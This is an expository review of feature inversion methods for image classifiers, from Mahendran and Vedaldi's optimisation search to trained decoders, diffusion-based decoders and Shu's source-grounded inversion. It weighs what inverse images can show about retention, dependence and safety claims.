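# Feature inversion as evidence: whether images of a model's internal features can show why it decided, and what they are worth for trust and safety verification

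## What is feature inversion, and what is it claimed to show?

Feature inversion is a family of methods for turning a neural network's internal state back into an input, usually an image, that a person can look at. Researchers use it mostly on networks that process images, such as classifiers and object detectors. The resulting picture, called the inverse image, is appealing because a person can recognise a dog's ear in it at a glance, but not in a list of tens of thousands of numbers. It is less clear what a viewer may conclude from the picture, and in particular whether it can show why the network gave its answer.

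### From a photograph to a label

An image classifier might label a photograph of a grey, thick-coated animal standing in snow as "wolf". The photograph enters the network as three numbers per pixel, the amounts of red, green and blue. The network is a chain of layers, each of which combines the previous layer's numbers using fixed weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the results. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over a large collection of labelled photographs until the network labels most of them correctly. Nobody chooses what the intermediate numbers should represent, so they need interpreting.

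A layer's representation of a photograph is the list of numbers it computes for that photograph. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) describe this list as a cube in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third runs over channels, each a detector that the network applies at every position. The researchers worked with GoogLeNet, which classifies images into 1,000 labels, and found even the hundreds of channels in a layer too many to show a user at once.

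A feature is a part of a representation that a researcher treats as one unit: a channel, a group of channels, or a direction (a weighted mixture of channels). The field uses the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: a single neuron, a direction, a component of a circuit, and an entry in the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary.) The choice of unit matters because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, so someone who had seen only the cats would mislabel it.

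The last layer produces one score per label, and the model chooses the label with the highest score. Suppose "wolf" scores 11.2 and the runner-up, "husky", scores 9.5. The decision margin is the difference, 1.7. The margin is more useful to track than the score for "wolf" alone, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the decision unchanged, while any change that pushes the margin below zero flips the label. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities also depends only on the differences between scores, so a margin of 1.7 makes "wolf" about five and a half times as probable as "husky".

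Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, splits a network at a chosen layer and writes the margin, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$m(x) = u^\top F(H(x))$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $H(x)$ is its representation at the chosen layer, and $F$ is everything the network computes after that layer. The list $u$ holds +1 for "wolf", −1 for "husky" and 0 for every other label, so the product is the wolf score minus the husky score. An inverse image depicts $H(x)$, but the decision also depends on $F$.

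### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have four ways of studying how an image model gets from a photograph to a label. All four can produce a picture, so they are easy to confuse, and the surest way to tell them apart is by the question each is used to answer.

Feature inversion is used to find out what information about an input remains in a model's layer. It takes the layer's representation of one photograph and computes an image from it. If the image computed from a photograph of a wolf keeps the wolf's outline but not its colour, that is a sign that the layer kept shape and dropped colour.

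In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained decoders, separate networks that map representations back to images, for an object detector called DETR and a classifier called the Vision Transformer. They then recoloured objects in photographs and inverted the results. A stop sign they had turned green came back green from DETR's early layers but red from its later ones, and a giraffe they had turned grey came back yellow from the later layers. The Vision Transformer's inverted images kept the altered colours at every stage they examined. They guessed from this that DETR would be less sensitive to colour, and checked by running both networks on recoloured images. DETR's performance held up, while the Vision Transformer's accuracy fell. The inverted images suggested the guess, but an ordinary performance test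 confirmed it, and that test compared two networks doing different tasks.

Activation maximisation creates an image that excites a chosen feature as strongly as possible. It needs no photograph, since the search usually begins with random noise and alters the pixels step by step to increase the feature's response. For some channel in the wolf classifier, the result might be a field of grey fur. Such an image shows what the channel responds to in general, but not whether it was active on this particular photograph. In *Feature Visualization*, which gave the technique its more common name, Olah and colleagues prefer optimisation to looking through photographs that excite a feature, because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". By "behavior" they mean the firing of the feature, not the label the network finally gives.

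Attribution scores the parts of an input, or of a representation, by their estimated influence on an output. The simple version in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises. Suppose a channel in the wolf classifier has activation 3.0 on our photograph, and the margin rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The channel's attribution is then 1.2, out of a margin of 1.7. This is an estimate because it assumes that the rate stays constant as the activation falls to zero.

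Only intervention directly measures how altering a feature affects the decision. The researcher sets the channel to zero, reruns the remaining layers and reads off the new margin. This is one form of ablation, which means removing a feature. Suppose the margin falls from 1.7 to 0.9. The true effect of removal is 0.8, smaller than the estimate of 1.2 because the later layers are not linear. The channel contributed to the decision, but the label is still "wolf" without it.

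The literature uses these terms less consistently. *Feature Visualization* notes that attribution had sometimes been called feature visualization too, and it lists inversion as another objective for the same kind of search, one that shows "what information a model keeps and what it throws away". Some papers also use "inversion" for the search for inputs that produce a given output. Suhail (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, trains a generator to produce inputs that a classifier will assign to a chosen label, without reference to any intermediate layer. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) also uses this broader sense and contrasts inversion with explanation, saying that an explanation concerns one input and one decision, whereas inversion shows what a model has learned in aggregate. That contrast does not fit the narrower method that Rathjens and colleagues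 use, which begins from one input but still leaves out the decision.

### The claim

The strongest case that advocates make for feature inversion begins with the claim that a network builds its answer through a hierarchy of features: edges in the early layers, then textures and shapes, then parts such as ears and muzzles, and finally the animal. They say inversion lets a person inspect this hierarchy layer by layer and feature by feature, and so tell whether the network answered "wolf" because of the muzzle or because of the snow. Snow would be a spurious cue, meaning that it accompanies the right answer in the training photographs but isn't a valid reason for it. On this view, a developer who finds that the network used the snow can repair it, and an inspector can check that the classifier won't make this mistake before anyone relies on it where mistakes have serious consequences.

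No single paper makes this whole argument, but each part of it has been published. The idea of a hierarchy appears in the subtitle of *Feature Visualization*, "How neural networks build up their understanding of images". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* follows GoogLeNet from edges in early layers to object parts in later ones, and gives the example of a Labrador whose floppy ears raise the score for its breed. It ends with the hope that interpretability will help in "building fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". It also proposes that people could give feedback on how a model reached a decision, so that training rewards the right reasons as well as the right answers, but warns that a model trained this way might learn to fool the people examining it.

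Papers on inversion itself make similar claims. Suhail presents network inversion as a way to "peek inside these black boxes" and make them "more interpretable and trustworthy", with safety-critical uses in mind. Rathjens and colleagues call interpretability essential for "ensuring reliability" and finding potential failure modes. *FeatInv* (2025) uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to produce the inverse images and presents them as showing how a sample "is perceived by the respective model". *VITAL* (2025), a method for making optimised images easier to understand, mentions "supporting safety-critical fields such as medicine" as a future possibility. Shu's *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) makes the most ambitious recent claim. It describes predictions as forming "through a hierarchy of internal representations" and inversion as an interface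 for revealing, among other things, "how the corresponding evidence shapes model decisions".

Papers in this area tend to mention reliability and safety in their opening and closing sentences, as a motive or a hope. Their experiments are narrower. Rathjens and colleagues, for instance, measured what colour and shape information two networks preserve. The more careful authors also state limits. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert write that feature visualisation "by itself" will never give a completely satisfactory understanding. The 2018 article concedes that feature visualisation does not explain why a network made its decisions, so its interfaces add attribution. It also says that a user would have to trust that neurons mean roughly the same thing from one image to the next, and that attribution methods are reliable.

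Shu's position changed within a year. The paper on source-grounded inversion supported its claim about decisions with both the images and separate interventions on the same features. The later paper uses inversion only to find hypotheses, and bases every claim about mechanism on measurements inside the network and on interventions. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) makes the modest claim that the images show deeper layers keeping the meaning of a picture and losing its appearance and spatial detail.

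### Four claims of rising strength

Getting from "this layer still contains the snow" to "this classifier is safe to use" takes several steps, and much of the disagreement over feature inversion comes from treating them as one. It helps to write out four separate claims about a property X, here the snow.

1. *Retention: the layer retains X.* The representation of this photograph carries information about the snow.
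2. *Response: the feature responds to X.* The value of this channel goes up when there is snow in the picture.
3. *Dependence: the decision depended on X.* The network would have given "wolf" a smaller margin, or chosen another label, had its internal trace of the snow been different.
4. *Safety: the system is safe in respect of X.* Within a stated range of photographs, snow never leads the classifier into a specified harmful error.

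Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. To show that a representation retains the snow, it is enough to recover the snow from it better than one could guess without it. An inverse image containing snow is evidence of retention, provided that the snow came from the network and not from the inversion method.

The claim that the channel responds to snow covers many photographs, so one inverse image cannot establish it. Testing the claim requires running the network on pictures with and without snow, including pale scenes such as sand or fog, because the channel may respond to brightness rather than snow.

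Showing that a decision depends on a channel requires intervening on the channel, because later layers may not use even one that tracks snow perfectly. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (2026) describes a decent test for AI systems that run wireless networks, where a feature carrying a concept from the network's protocol "may still play no part in the decision". The test is to remove the features that match a concept and see whether the decisions change. Removing many features at once damages almost any model, so the procedure compares the result with that of removing random features. It also checks that the damage falls mainly on the decisions the concept ought to govern, such as handovers.

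A safety claim covers every photograph in the range and the whole network. Intervening on one channel for one photograph does not show what will happen with the next photograph, or whether the snow affects the score through another channel. Safety verification therefore needs an argument that covers the inputs and the routes through the network, and none of the four kinds of evidence provides one by itself.

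*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks pack many features into few dimensions, similarly grades claims about features on six levels. At the first level, some decoder predicts the feature better with the representation than a predictor does without it. At the second, a decoder of a stated type reads the feature's value to a set accuracy. The third requires recovering the feature's own direction, the fourth requires replacing the representation with a reconstruction that leaves the network's behaviour intact, and the fifth requires changing behaviour by intervening on the feature. At the sixth, the account has to predict outcomes not used to build it. Retention belongs on the first two levels and dependence on the fifth, and the scale does not cover safety.

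The survey warns that its levels do not form a chain of logical implications, and neither do the four claims here. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before, but a later claim need not imply the earlier ones. The simplest way for the wolf classifier to be safe with respect to snow is for the dependence claim to be false for every photograph in the range, even if many layers retain the snow and some channels respond to it. In that case, finding snow in an inverse image does not reveal a fault, and the rest of the network still needs checking if the image shows none.

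## How is an internal feature turned back into an image?

Whether the snow in an inverse image came from the network or from the inversion method depends on how the method makes the image. A classifier's layers merge inputs that differ only in ways that don't affect the label, so many photographs end up with nearly the same representation, and the representation alone doesn't determine which one to draw. Every method therefore has to use something else as well. Depending on the method, this is a rule about what photographs look like, a decoder's training set, an image generator, or the original photograph's own path through the network.

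### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated inversion as a search. They start from random noise, run it through the network, compare its representation with that of the target photograph, and adjust the pixels to shrink the difference. With $x_0$ for the photograph and $H$ for the network up to the chosen layer, the search looks for the image $x$ that minimises (leaving out a scaling constant)

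$$\frac{\|H(x)-H(x_0)\|^2}{\|H(x_0)\|^2}+\lambda_\alpha R_\alpha(x)+\lambda_V R_V(x)$$

The fraction measures the mismatch between the two representations and reaches zero when they agree. The other two terms are image priors, weighted by the constants $\lambda_\alpha$ and $\lambda_V$. $R_\alpha$ sums the sixth power of each pixel's distance from the average. A pixel twice as far from the average adds 64 times as much to this sum, which keeps brightness values from becoming extreme. $R_V$ sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalizes speckled images more than smooth ones.

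The squaring in $R_V$ came from trial and error. An earlier version of the prior penalized the size of each change between neighbouring pixels rather than its square, and the inverse images came out covered in isolated spikes. Without squaring, a brightness change of 100 gets a penalty of 100 whether it happens in one jump or in ten steps of 10, so the prior doesn't favour gradual changes over spikes at the few pixels that survive a network's downsampling. With squaring, the jump gets a penalty of 10,000 and the ten steps get 1,000 in total. This removes the spikes but also blurs real edges.

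The minimisation uses backpropagation, as network training does, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to reduce the error. The search runs for hundreds of steps, with the step size cut tenfold along the way, and takes about six seconds per image on a graphics processor. The method needs no training, but the full search must be repeated for every new image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this to AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, followed by three fully connected layers, in which each number can depend on the whole image. They inverted each of its 20 processing steps for 100 photographs that the network had not trained on. Images from the first few steps were close to copies of the originals. Those from all the convolutional layers remained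 photographically faithful, though increasingly fuzzy. After the first fully connected layer, the images showed arrangements of parts similar but not identical to the original's. By the last step, the image reconstructed from a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. Inverting the deepest layers still recovered recognisable traces of an abstract pattern that belonged to none of AlexNet's 1,000 classes.

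They also inverted parts of a layer. AlexNet's early filters form two separate groups. Images from one group showed mostly smooth colour and images from the other mostly fine changes in brightness, a difference nobody had designed. When they inverted only a central patch of a layer, the region of the photograph that appeared was sometimes much smaller than the region that could in principle have influenced the patch.

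The reported error is the distance between the two representations, divided by the average distance between the representations of two test photographs. At the prior strengths that the researchers judged best, it was 10% at the first layer, 8.5% at the last, and 12% to 20% at most layers in between. The last layer has the lowest error but the least faithful picture because the search there can adjust about 155,000 pixel values to match only 1,000 numbers. A low error means that the search found an image with the right representation, but it is weak evidence that the image resembles the original. When the researchers weakened the prior considerably, the match stayed very accurate while the pictures lost nearly all resemblance to photographs.

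The field began with this search but now mostly uses other methods. Rathjens and colleagues say later work set out to reduce the computation the search requires and its sensitivity to the choice of prior.

### Training a decoder

The obvious way to avoid a fresh search for every image is to pay the cost once. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, ran the ImageNet training photographs through a frozen AlexNet, recorded the representations, and trained a second network $f$ to predict each photograph from its representation. The training loss was the squared pixel error,

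$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-f(H(x))\|^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training photographs. This differs from the search in what it penalises. The search compares representations and never compares the inverse image with the photograph, whereas the decoder's loss compares pixels and never checks whether the decoder's output would produce the right representation.

The decoder that minimizes the squared error is $f(h)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid H(x)=h]$, the average of all photographs that have representation $h$, weighted by how common they are. This explains how the pictures look. If half the photographs compatible with a representation show a red car and half show the same car in blue, a decoder that always paints the car red is exactly right half the time and badly wrong otherwise. Painting it purple is always somewhat wrong, but the average squared error is half as large, so training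 pushes the decoder toward purple even though none of the photographs shows a purple car. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore interpret blur as a measure of what the representation leaves undetermined, and sharp content as what can be inferred from it with confidence.

A decoder can infer parts of an image from general knowledge of photographs. The researchers also inverted HOG, a hand-designed summary of the directions of edges in an image. They computed it from greyscale pictures, so it contained no colour, and all the colour in the decoder's output came from its training set. The decoder still coloured grass, trees, sky and sea mostly correctly, though it left some regions grey, including people, and sometimes got a colour wrong.

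On AlexNet, images decoded from the convolutional layers resembled the originals and lost fine detail with depth, much as before. The pixel error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. But colours and the rough positions of objects survived even in images decoded from the 1,000 final scores, whereas the search had lost both in its images from the deep layers. This is probably because the search stops at an approximate match. Most of the information about the picture in the final scores is in the small values for classes the network did not choose, and an image can get those slightly wrong and still match closely. A decoder trained on a million examples learns to use these small differences.

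Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether the decoder was inventing the colours. They shifted the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions, then inverted AlexNet's final scores for each. The reconstructions showed the altered colours. Blue apples must have been rare in the training set, so the blue can only have come through AlexNet.

They then tested how the layers hold this information. In the first two fully connected layers, they set every active unit to the same constant, so that only the pattern of active units remained. The pictures hardly changed, especially for the first layer. Switching off a random half of the units did much more damage. They also trained AlexNet and the decoder together for reconstruction, as an upper bound on what the architecture could preserve, and got a nearly perfect image from the last convolutional layer. Since that layer could retain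 the detail, most of the loss at that depth comes from training AlexNet to classify.

A trained decoder reconstructs an image in about five milliseconds. But each layer needs its own decoder, and training each one takes between 15 and 60 passes through the training photographs. Rathjens and colleagues say this is why trained decoders have seen limited use on the larger networks that followed AlexNet.

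### One inverse module per stage

Rathjens and colleagues cut the network into stages and train a small inverse module for each. The module for stage $j$ receives the representation at the end of that stage and predicts the representation at its beginning:

$$\min_{g_j}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|H_{j-1}(x)-g_j(H_j(x))\|^2$$

Applying $g_3$, then $g_2$, then $g_1$ turns features from stage 3 into an image. Each module is trained independently and reused for every later stage. In a network with $p$ parameters and $n$ equal stages, the modules need $p$ parameters in total, regardless of the number of stages. Classic decoders that mirror the network need about $p(n+1)/2$, because each one must undo its own stage and all the earlier ones. For DETR, which the researchers divided into four stages, the modules had 96 million parameters and the classic decoders had 358 million. Each pass over the training data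 took 51 minutes with the modules and 114 with the classic decoders. For the Vision Transformer, the two parameter counts were about equal, because the researchers looked at only two stages and the first is tiny.

Classic decoders came closer to the original pixels than modular ones on every network and at nearly every stage, but the modular images from deep stages were sometimes easier to recognise. Swin, a relative of the Vision Transformer, correctly labelled 46% of the modular images from its last stage and 17% of the classic ones. Rathjens and colleagues explain that a classic decoder fills in missing information with the average of the data set, which looks like grey fog, while a module in the middle of the chain has to output a plausible intermediate representation and so produces definite content. This makes the modular images more legible but less reliable as records. From DETR's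 decoder stage onwards, they still contained recognisable objects but were further from the originals, pixel for pixel, than a single featureless average image would have been.

The most detailed study of what modern image networks retain, as shown by inversion, compares DETR with the Vision Transformer. DETR passes the photograph through a convolutional network called a backbone, then an encoder, a decoder (part of the detector, unrelated to inversion) and a prediction head. The Vision Transformer cuts the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and handles each as a "token", a list of numbers that its layers update. The two networks differed most clearly in how they handled colour, as with the recoloured stop sign and giraffe. Across six colour treatments of each object, the inverse images grew more alike through DETR's encoder, while the differences between them stayed almost constant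 through the Vision Transformer.

Shape followed the same pattern. The Vision Transformer's inverse images kept outlines and positions. In images inverted from DETR's later stages, a person with a raised hand became taller and had the hand lowered, a man wearing a tie gained a suit, a horse faced the other way, and bollards and a picture frame disappeared. Objects that DETR failed to detect, such as a bicycle, tended to fade from stage to stage, and false detections tended to look increasingly like the wrong object.

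It is hard to tell from the pictures alone how much of this comes from DETR and how much from the inverse modules. The modules learned from ordinary photographs, in which men with ties usually wear suits and stop signs are red. In one variant, Rathjens and colleagues gave the last module only the top label and bounding box of each detected object, and something like a second person appeared next to a horse. They take such additions as signs of what DETR has learned about objects that occur together, but a module trained on the same kind of scenes could add them by itself. The stop sign that turned from green to red is weaker evidence than AlexNet's blue apple for a similar reason. A decoder can't produce an unusual colour unless the representation encodes it, but it may produce the usual colour even when the representation retains traces of the unusual one.

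In one experiment, the researchers tested for this problem by replacing a random fifth of the tokens with identical noise and inverting the result. In the Vision Transformer, the noise appeared in exactly the corresponding patches, even after the whole encoder. In DETR it vanished, which could have meant that DETR spreads information across tokens or that the inverse module was filling in the noisy patches. So they trained a restricted inverse module that had to draw each patch using only its own token. The noisy patches were then visible straight after the backbone, but when noise added there passed through DETR's encoder, they became nearly impossible to find. This showed that the encoder does mix information across positions, and that the unrestricted module had hidden some of the noise.

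They also tested possible causes of the contrast. A network with the Vision Transformer's architecture but different training data and procedure behaved like it, which is evidence against the data as the cause. Inverse images from a DETR retrained to classify ImageNet photographs still drifted towards typical colours and shapes, which is evidence against the task. Removing one block and then two from DETR's backbone made the inverse images steadily more faithful, though removing both also lowered accuracy by about 15%. They conclude that the convolutional backbone is a major reason for the contrast, but do not claim it is the only one.

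### Borrowing an image generator

Many different images can produce similar features in a deep layer, and averaging them gives a blurred image. Mahendran and Vedaldi ended their paper with a plan to try more expressive image priors, and a modern image generator is about as expressive as a prior can be. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. It learns how to remove the noise from a vast number of pictures.

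*FeatInv* freezes such a model and attaches a trainable copy of some of its blocks, a design known as ControlNet. The copy receives the feature map to be inverted and adds its output to the frozen model's at several points. The weights on these connections start at zero, so training begins from the unaltered generator. For the classifier ResNet50, the feature map is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels, which a small network enlarges to the 32 by 32 grid that the generator uses. Training minimizes the generator's usual loss, the error in predicting the noise. It took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors and must be repeated for each model and each layer. Generating 10,000 images with 50 steps each took roughly 12 hours on one processor, or a little over four seconds per image.

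The method produces a different picture from each random start. Each picture is a sample from the photographs compatible with the representation, whereas a classic decoder returns their average. Every sample looks like a real photograph, so blur no longer shows which details the layer lost. Grass that the representation specified looks as sharp as grass that the generator added, and a viewer can tell them apart only by comparing several samples.

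The researchers checked the samples by running them back through the classifier. The top label matched that of the original photograph in 63% of cases with ResNet50, and in 76% and 81% with two more recent classifiers, ConvNeXt and SwinV2. When the generator received only an average over positions instead of the full grid, the match dropped to between 18% and 23%, which shows that spatial layout matters. However, two of the researchers' controls suggest that label agreement is not a demanding test. When the same generator received only a text prompt naming a class, ResNet50 recognised that class in 68% of the images. Images made from SwinV2's features also matched ResNet50's label for the original photograph 77% of the time, more often than images made from ResNet50's own features did. Label agreement seems to reflect how much a sample resembles the photograph more than how well it captures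 a particular model's representation.

Similarity between feature maps is a closer check. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was 0.40 for ResNet50, 0.61 for ConvNeXt and 0.57 for SwinV2. A sample can therefore look convincing even though much of the representation still differs.

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) returned to a plain decoder with squared pixel error and used it to compare image encoders, networks that convert pictures into features for other systems to use. SigLIP learned by matching images with captions. SigLIP2 has the same architecture but was also trained to write captions, predict hidden parts of an image and imitate its own outputs. The researchers trained the same type of decoder for each encoder on 115,000 photographs. They then used a third network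 to extract features from each original and its reconstruction, and scored the reconstruction by how similar the two sets of features were. SigLIP2 scored higher at all four image sizes tested.

For the smallest size, both encoders produce 150,528 numbers per image, as many as the picture has pixel values, so SigLIP's poorer images can't be due to having too few numbers. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. This is the natural explanation, but the training data also differed, since SigLIP learned from English captions and SigLIP2 from captions in several languages. The ranking reflects only what this four-block decoder could recover, and the features may contain information it failed to extract.

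Reconstruction also lets researchers edit a representation and see the effect. Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels of 1,024 photographs and fitted a single matrix $Q$ that converts the features of each original into those of its swapped version, position by position. They required $Q$ to preserve lengths and to undo itself when applied twice, as a colour swap does. On new photographs, applying $Q$ to the features and decoding them gave nearly the same picture as swapping the colours first, then encoding and decoding the result. The decoder had never trained on swapped images, so it is unlikely to have produced the correspondence itself. A matrix fitted to convert greyscale features into colour features also worked, at least for things with predictable colours, such as skin, grass and sky.

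*FeatInv* edits groups of feature directions to find out what they represent. It scales a group down to a quarter of its strength, generates images from the original and weakened features with the same random starts, and marks the pixels that change. For photographs of indigo buntings, three groups in ConvNeXt corresponded to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches. This comparison shows how the generated image changes but does not measure the effect on the predicted label.

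### Running the original computation backwards

The methods described so far use only the representation, not the photograph it came from. In two single-author preprints from 2026, Shu uses the photograph as well. In the paper on source-grounded inversion, Shu argues that a search or a decoder produces some image that fits the representation, whereas the question is what the feature picked out of the original image. Shu proposes sending the feature back through the same computation that produced it.

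Ordinary backpropagation already carries a signal from a feature back to the input. At each layer, it multiplies the incoming signal by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian $J$, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. The result, called the vector-Jacobian product, is generally not an inverse image, because the transpose repeats the layer's scaling instead of undoing it. For example, a layer that doubles its first input and halves its second turns (1, 1) into (2, 0.5). Multiplying by the transpose doubles and halves again, which gives (4, 0.25), while an inverse would return (1, 1). The transpose equals the inverse only when the layer either drops each direction completely or passes it on at its original strength.

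In this example the repair is easy: multiply the first number by a quarter and the second by four. Shu learns such repairs from data. For each chosen boundary $v$ in the network, one runs a set of calibration images forward, sends the next boundary's activations back to $v$ as a vector-Jacobian product $R_v$, and fits the matrix that best predicts the true activations $H_v$ from $R_v$:

$$G_v=S_{HR}\,(S_{RR}+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

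$S_{HR}$ measures how the true activations vary with the returned signal, and $S_{RR}$ measures how the returned signal's components vary with each other. The formula, which engineers call a Wiener filter, is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the matrix from over-amplifying directions the network had almost erased. Shu first applies a Fourier transform over positions, then fits a separate matrix over channels for each spatial frequency.

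The same repair matrix is used for all images, but in many layers $J$ changes from image to image. Suppose that for a particular photograph the example layer multiplies its second input by 0.25 instead of the usual 0.5. The output is then (2, 0.25), the returned signal is (4, 0.0625), and the fixed repair gives (1, 0.25), which is too small in the second place. A second correction starts by multiplying this estimate by the photograph's $J$, which gives (2, 0.0625). This falls short of the actual output by 0.1875 in the second place. Sending the shortfall back through the transpose gives a second signal, which a second fitted matrix, $D_v$, converts into an adjustment to the estimate.

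To invert a feature, one keeps the selected channels or positions of the chosen layer, sets the rest to zero, and applies both corrections at the nearest boundary. The resulting estimate replaces the activations there, and the procedure repeats at each earlier boundary until it reaches the pixels. This takes a single pass with no search, and the same matrices work for new photographs, layers and channels. Calibration adds work, however. The Vision Transformer runs used 4,096 images for it, and Shu's comparison of cumulative running time against optimisation leaves it out. The corrections contain no constant term, so they cannot add a fixed template to every picture, and a feature set to zero returns a blank image.

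The missing detail now comes from the photograph itself, because each $J$ depends on which units the photograph switched on and which pixels were selected at each pooling step. Shu acknowledges that the inverse depends jointly on the feature and the photograph's path, and reports that swapping in another photograph's path redirects the picture. In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi had already distinguished their search from DeConvNet, which also feeds information from intermediate layers into its pictures. In their account, DeConvNet shows how an output came about, while inversion from the representation alone shows what the output preserves. By that distinction, Shu's method belongs with DeConvNet. An outline of a wolf in one of Shu's images does not prove that the chosen layer retained the outline, since earlier layers could have contributed it through $J$.

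The other preprint, Shu's *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), makes a lighter correction. Its method also sends a channel's activations back as a vector-Jacobian product, but at each stage it only standardises the signal's mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and offset to each channel. Training takes 10,000 steps and minimises the difference between the photograph and the image rebuilt from the deepest stage. The scales and offsets have no spatial pattern, so all the spatial structure comes from the frozen network's derivatives.

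On ImageNet photographs and ResNet50, these images scored 0.417 for structural similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. A trained decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox's type scored 0.159, the optimisation search 0.075 and the uncorrected signal 0.048. The comparison favours Shu's method regardless of how well it inverts features, because it had more information than the decoder and the search, which received only the representation. The scores also depend on the resolution at which the images are compared. On small images from the CIFAR-100 data set, enlarged to 224 pixels a side, the trained decoder scored 0.603 and Shu's method 0.329. When Shu shrank the same outputs back to 32 pixels, the decoder scored 0.275 and Shu's method 0.444.

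Shu finds that each channel deep in a network, inverted alone, yields a picture of most of the scene, and concludes that deep channels share scene content and differ in the smaller part that remains. But some of the shared scene may come from the inversion process, because the signal from every channel passes back through the same early layers with the same input photograph.

### The families side by side

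| Family | What the method receives | What the researcher fits | Cost | Source of the missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | The representation | The pixels, afresh for each image | About 6 seconds per image, no training | Hand-written rules on smoothness and brightness, and the random start |
| Trained decoder (Dosovitskiy and Brox; Allakhverdov and colleagues) | The representation | One decoder per layer or encoder | Long training, then about 5 milliseconds per image for AlexNet | An average over compatible training photographs |
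| Modular decoder (Rathjens and colleagues) | The representation | One inverse module per stage | For DETR, 96 million parameters against 358 million for classic decoders | An average at every stage of the chain |
| Diffusion decoder (*FeatInv*) | The last feature map that still has positions | A control branch on a frozen generator | 45 to 60 hours on two processors per model, then about 4 seconds per image | The generator's training pictures and the random start |
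| Source-grounded inversion (Shu) | The selected feature and the photograph's forward pass | Two regression matrices per boundary | One calibration, then one reverse pass per query | The network's derivatives at that photograph |
| Calibrated backpropagation (Shu) | The selected channel and the photograph's forward pass | A scale and an offset per channel at each stage | 10,000 training steps, then one reverse pass per channel | The network's derivatives at that photograph |

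## How much of an inverse image comes from the network, and how much from the method?

Every inversion method adds information to the representation to produce an image. The more images share that representation, the more the method can add, and for a deep layer an enormous number do.

The sharing comes from ordinary arithmetic. A unit that adds two neighbouring pixels returns 8 for the pair (3, 5) and also for (4, 4). The nonlinear function in many image classifiers replaces negative numbers with zero, so −2 and −7 both become 0. Some networks also keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, and the smaller ones can then change without affecting anything later. More generally, if a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with more columns than rows, some directions $d$ satisfy $Wd=0$, and then

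$$W(x+td)=Wx$$

for every number $t$. A deep classifier stacks dozens of these steps. All the preimages of the wolf photograph's representation also get the same label with the same margin, because the remaining layers receive identical numbers for each. The network's answer therefore gives no reason to prefer one preimage over another.

Shu measured how loosely a deep representation constrains the picture. For each of 16 photographs, an optimisation search looked for images whose representation in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, matched the photograph's. It ran for 2,000 steps from each of three random starting images, with rules against roughness and extreme pixel values. The resulting representations matched the target well (cosine similarity 0.958), but the images themselves had a cosine similarity of 0.035 with the photograph and 0.101 with one another.

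These low figures may overstate how much the images differ. Pixel cosine compares two images position by position, so a wolf drawn slightly to the left of the original can score close to zero, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had already produced flamingos in the wrong places. A match of 0.958 is also not exact, and a longer search might have narrowed the spread. Still, the test shows that a close match in the representation leaves the pixels almost entirely undetermined.

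### What an image prior adds

An image prior selects a preimage that looks like a photograph, so the viewer does not see how strange the other preimages are. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied these stranger preimages in *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer, such as two mixtures of light that both appear yellow. The researchers started from noise and generated images and sounds that a chosen stage of a model represents almost exactly as it represents a natural image or sound. When asked to identify them, people often could not recognise the metamers of late stages, and other models often failed too.

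Suppose an inverse image of the wolf classifier shows a convincing wolf. The same layer may respond identically to a patch of coloured texture in which nobody would see an animal. Both images are preimages of that response, and the method produced the wolf because of its prior. The picture is still evidence that the representation is compatible with a wolf, but a viewer could easily conclude that the network recognises wolves as people do.

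A network's training partly determines how strange its preimages look. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training photograph slightly to cause errors, and the network learns to answer correctly anyway. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) inverted networks trained this way in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. Their search matched only the representation, with no rules about smoothness or brightness, but still returned images that resembled the target. On ordinarily trained networks, the same kind of search found images that looked nothing like the target, although their representations matched. Feather and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though not as recognisable as natural stimuli.

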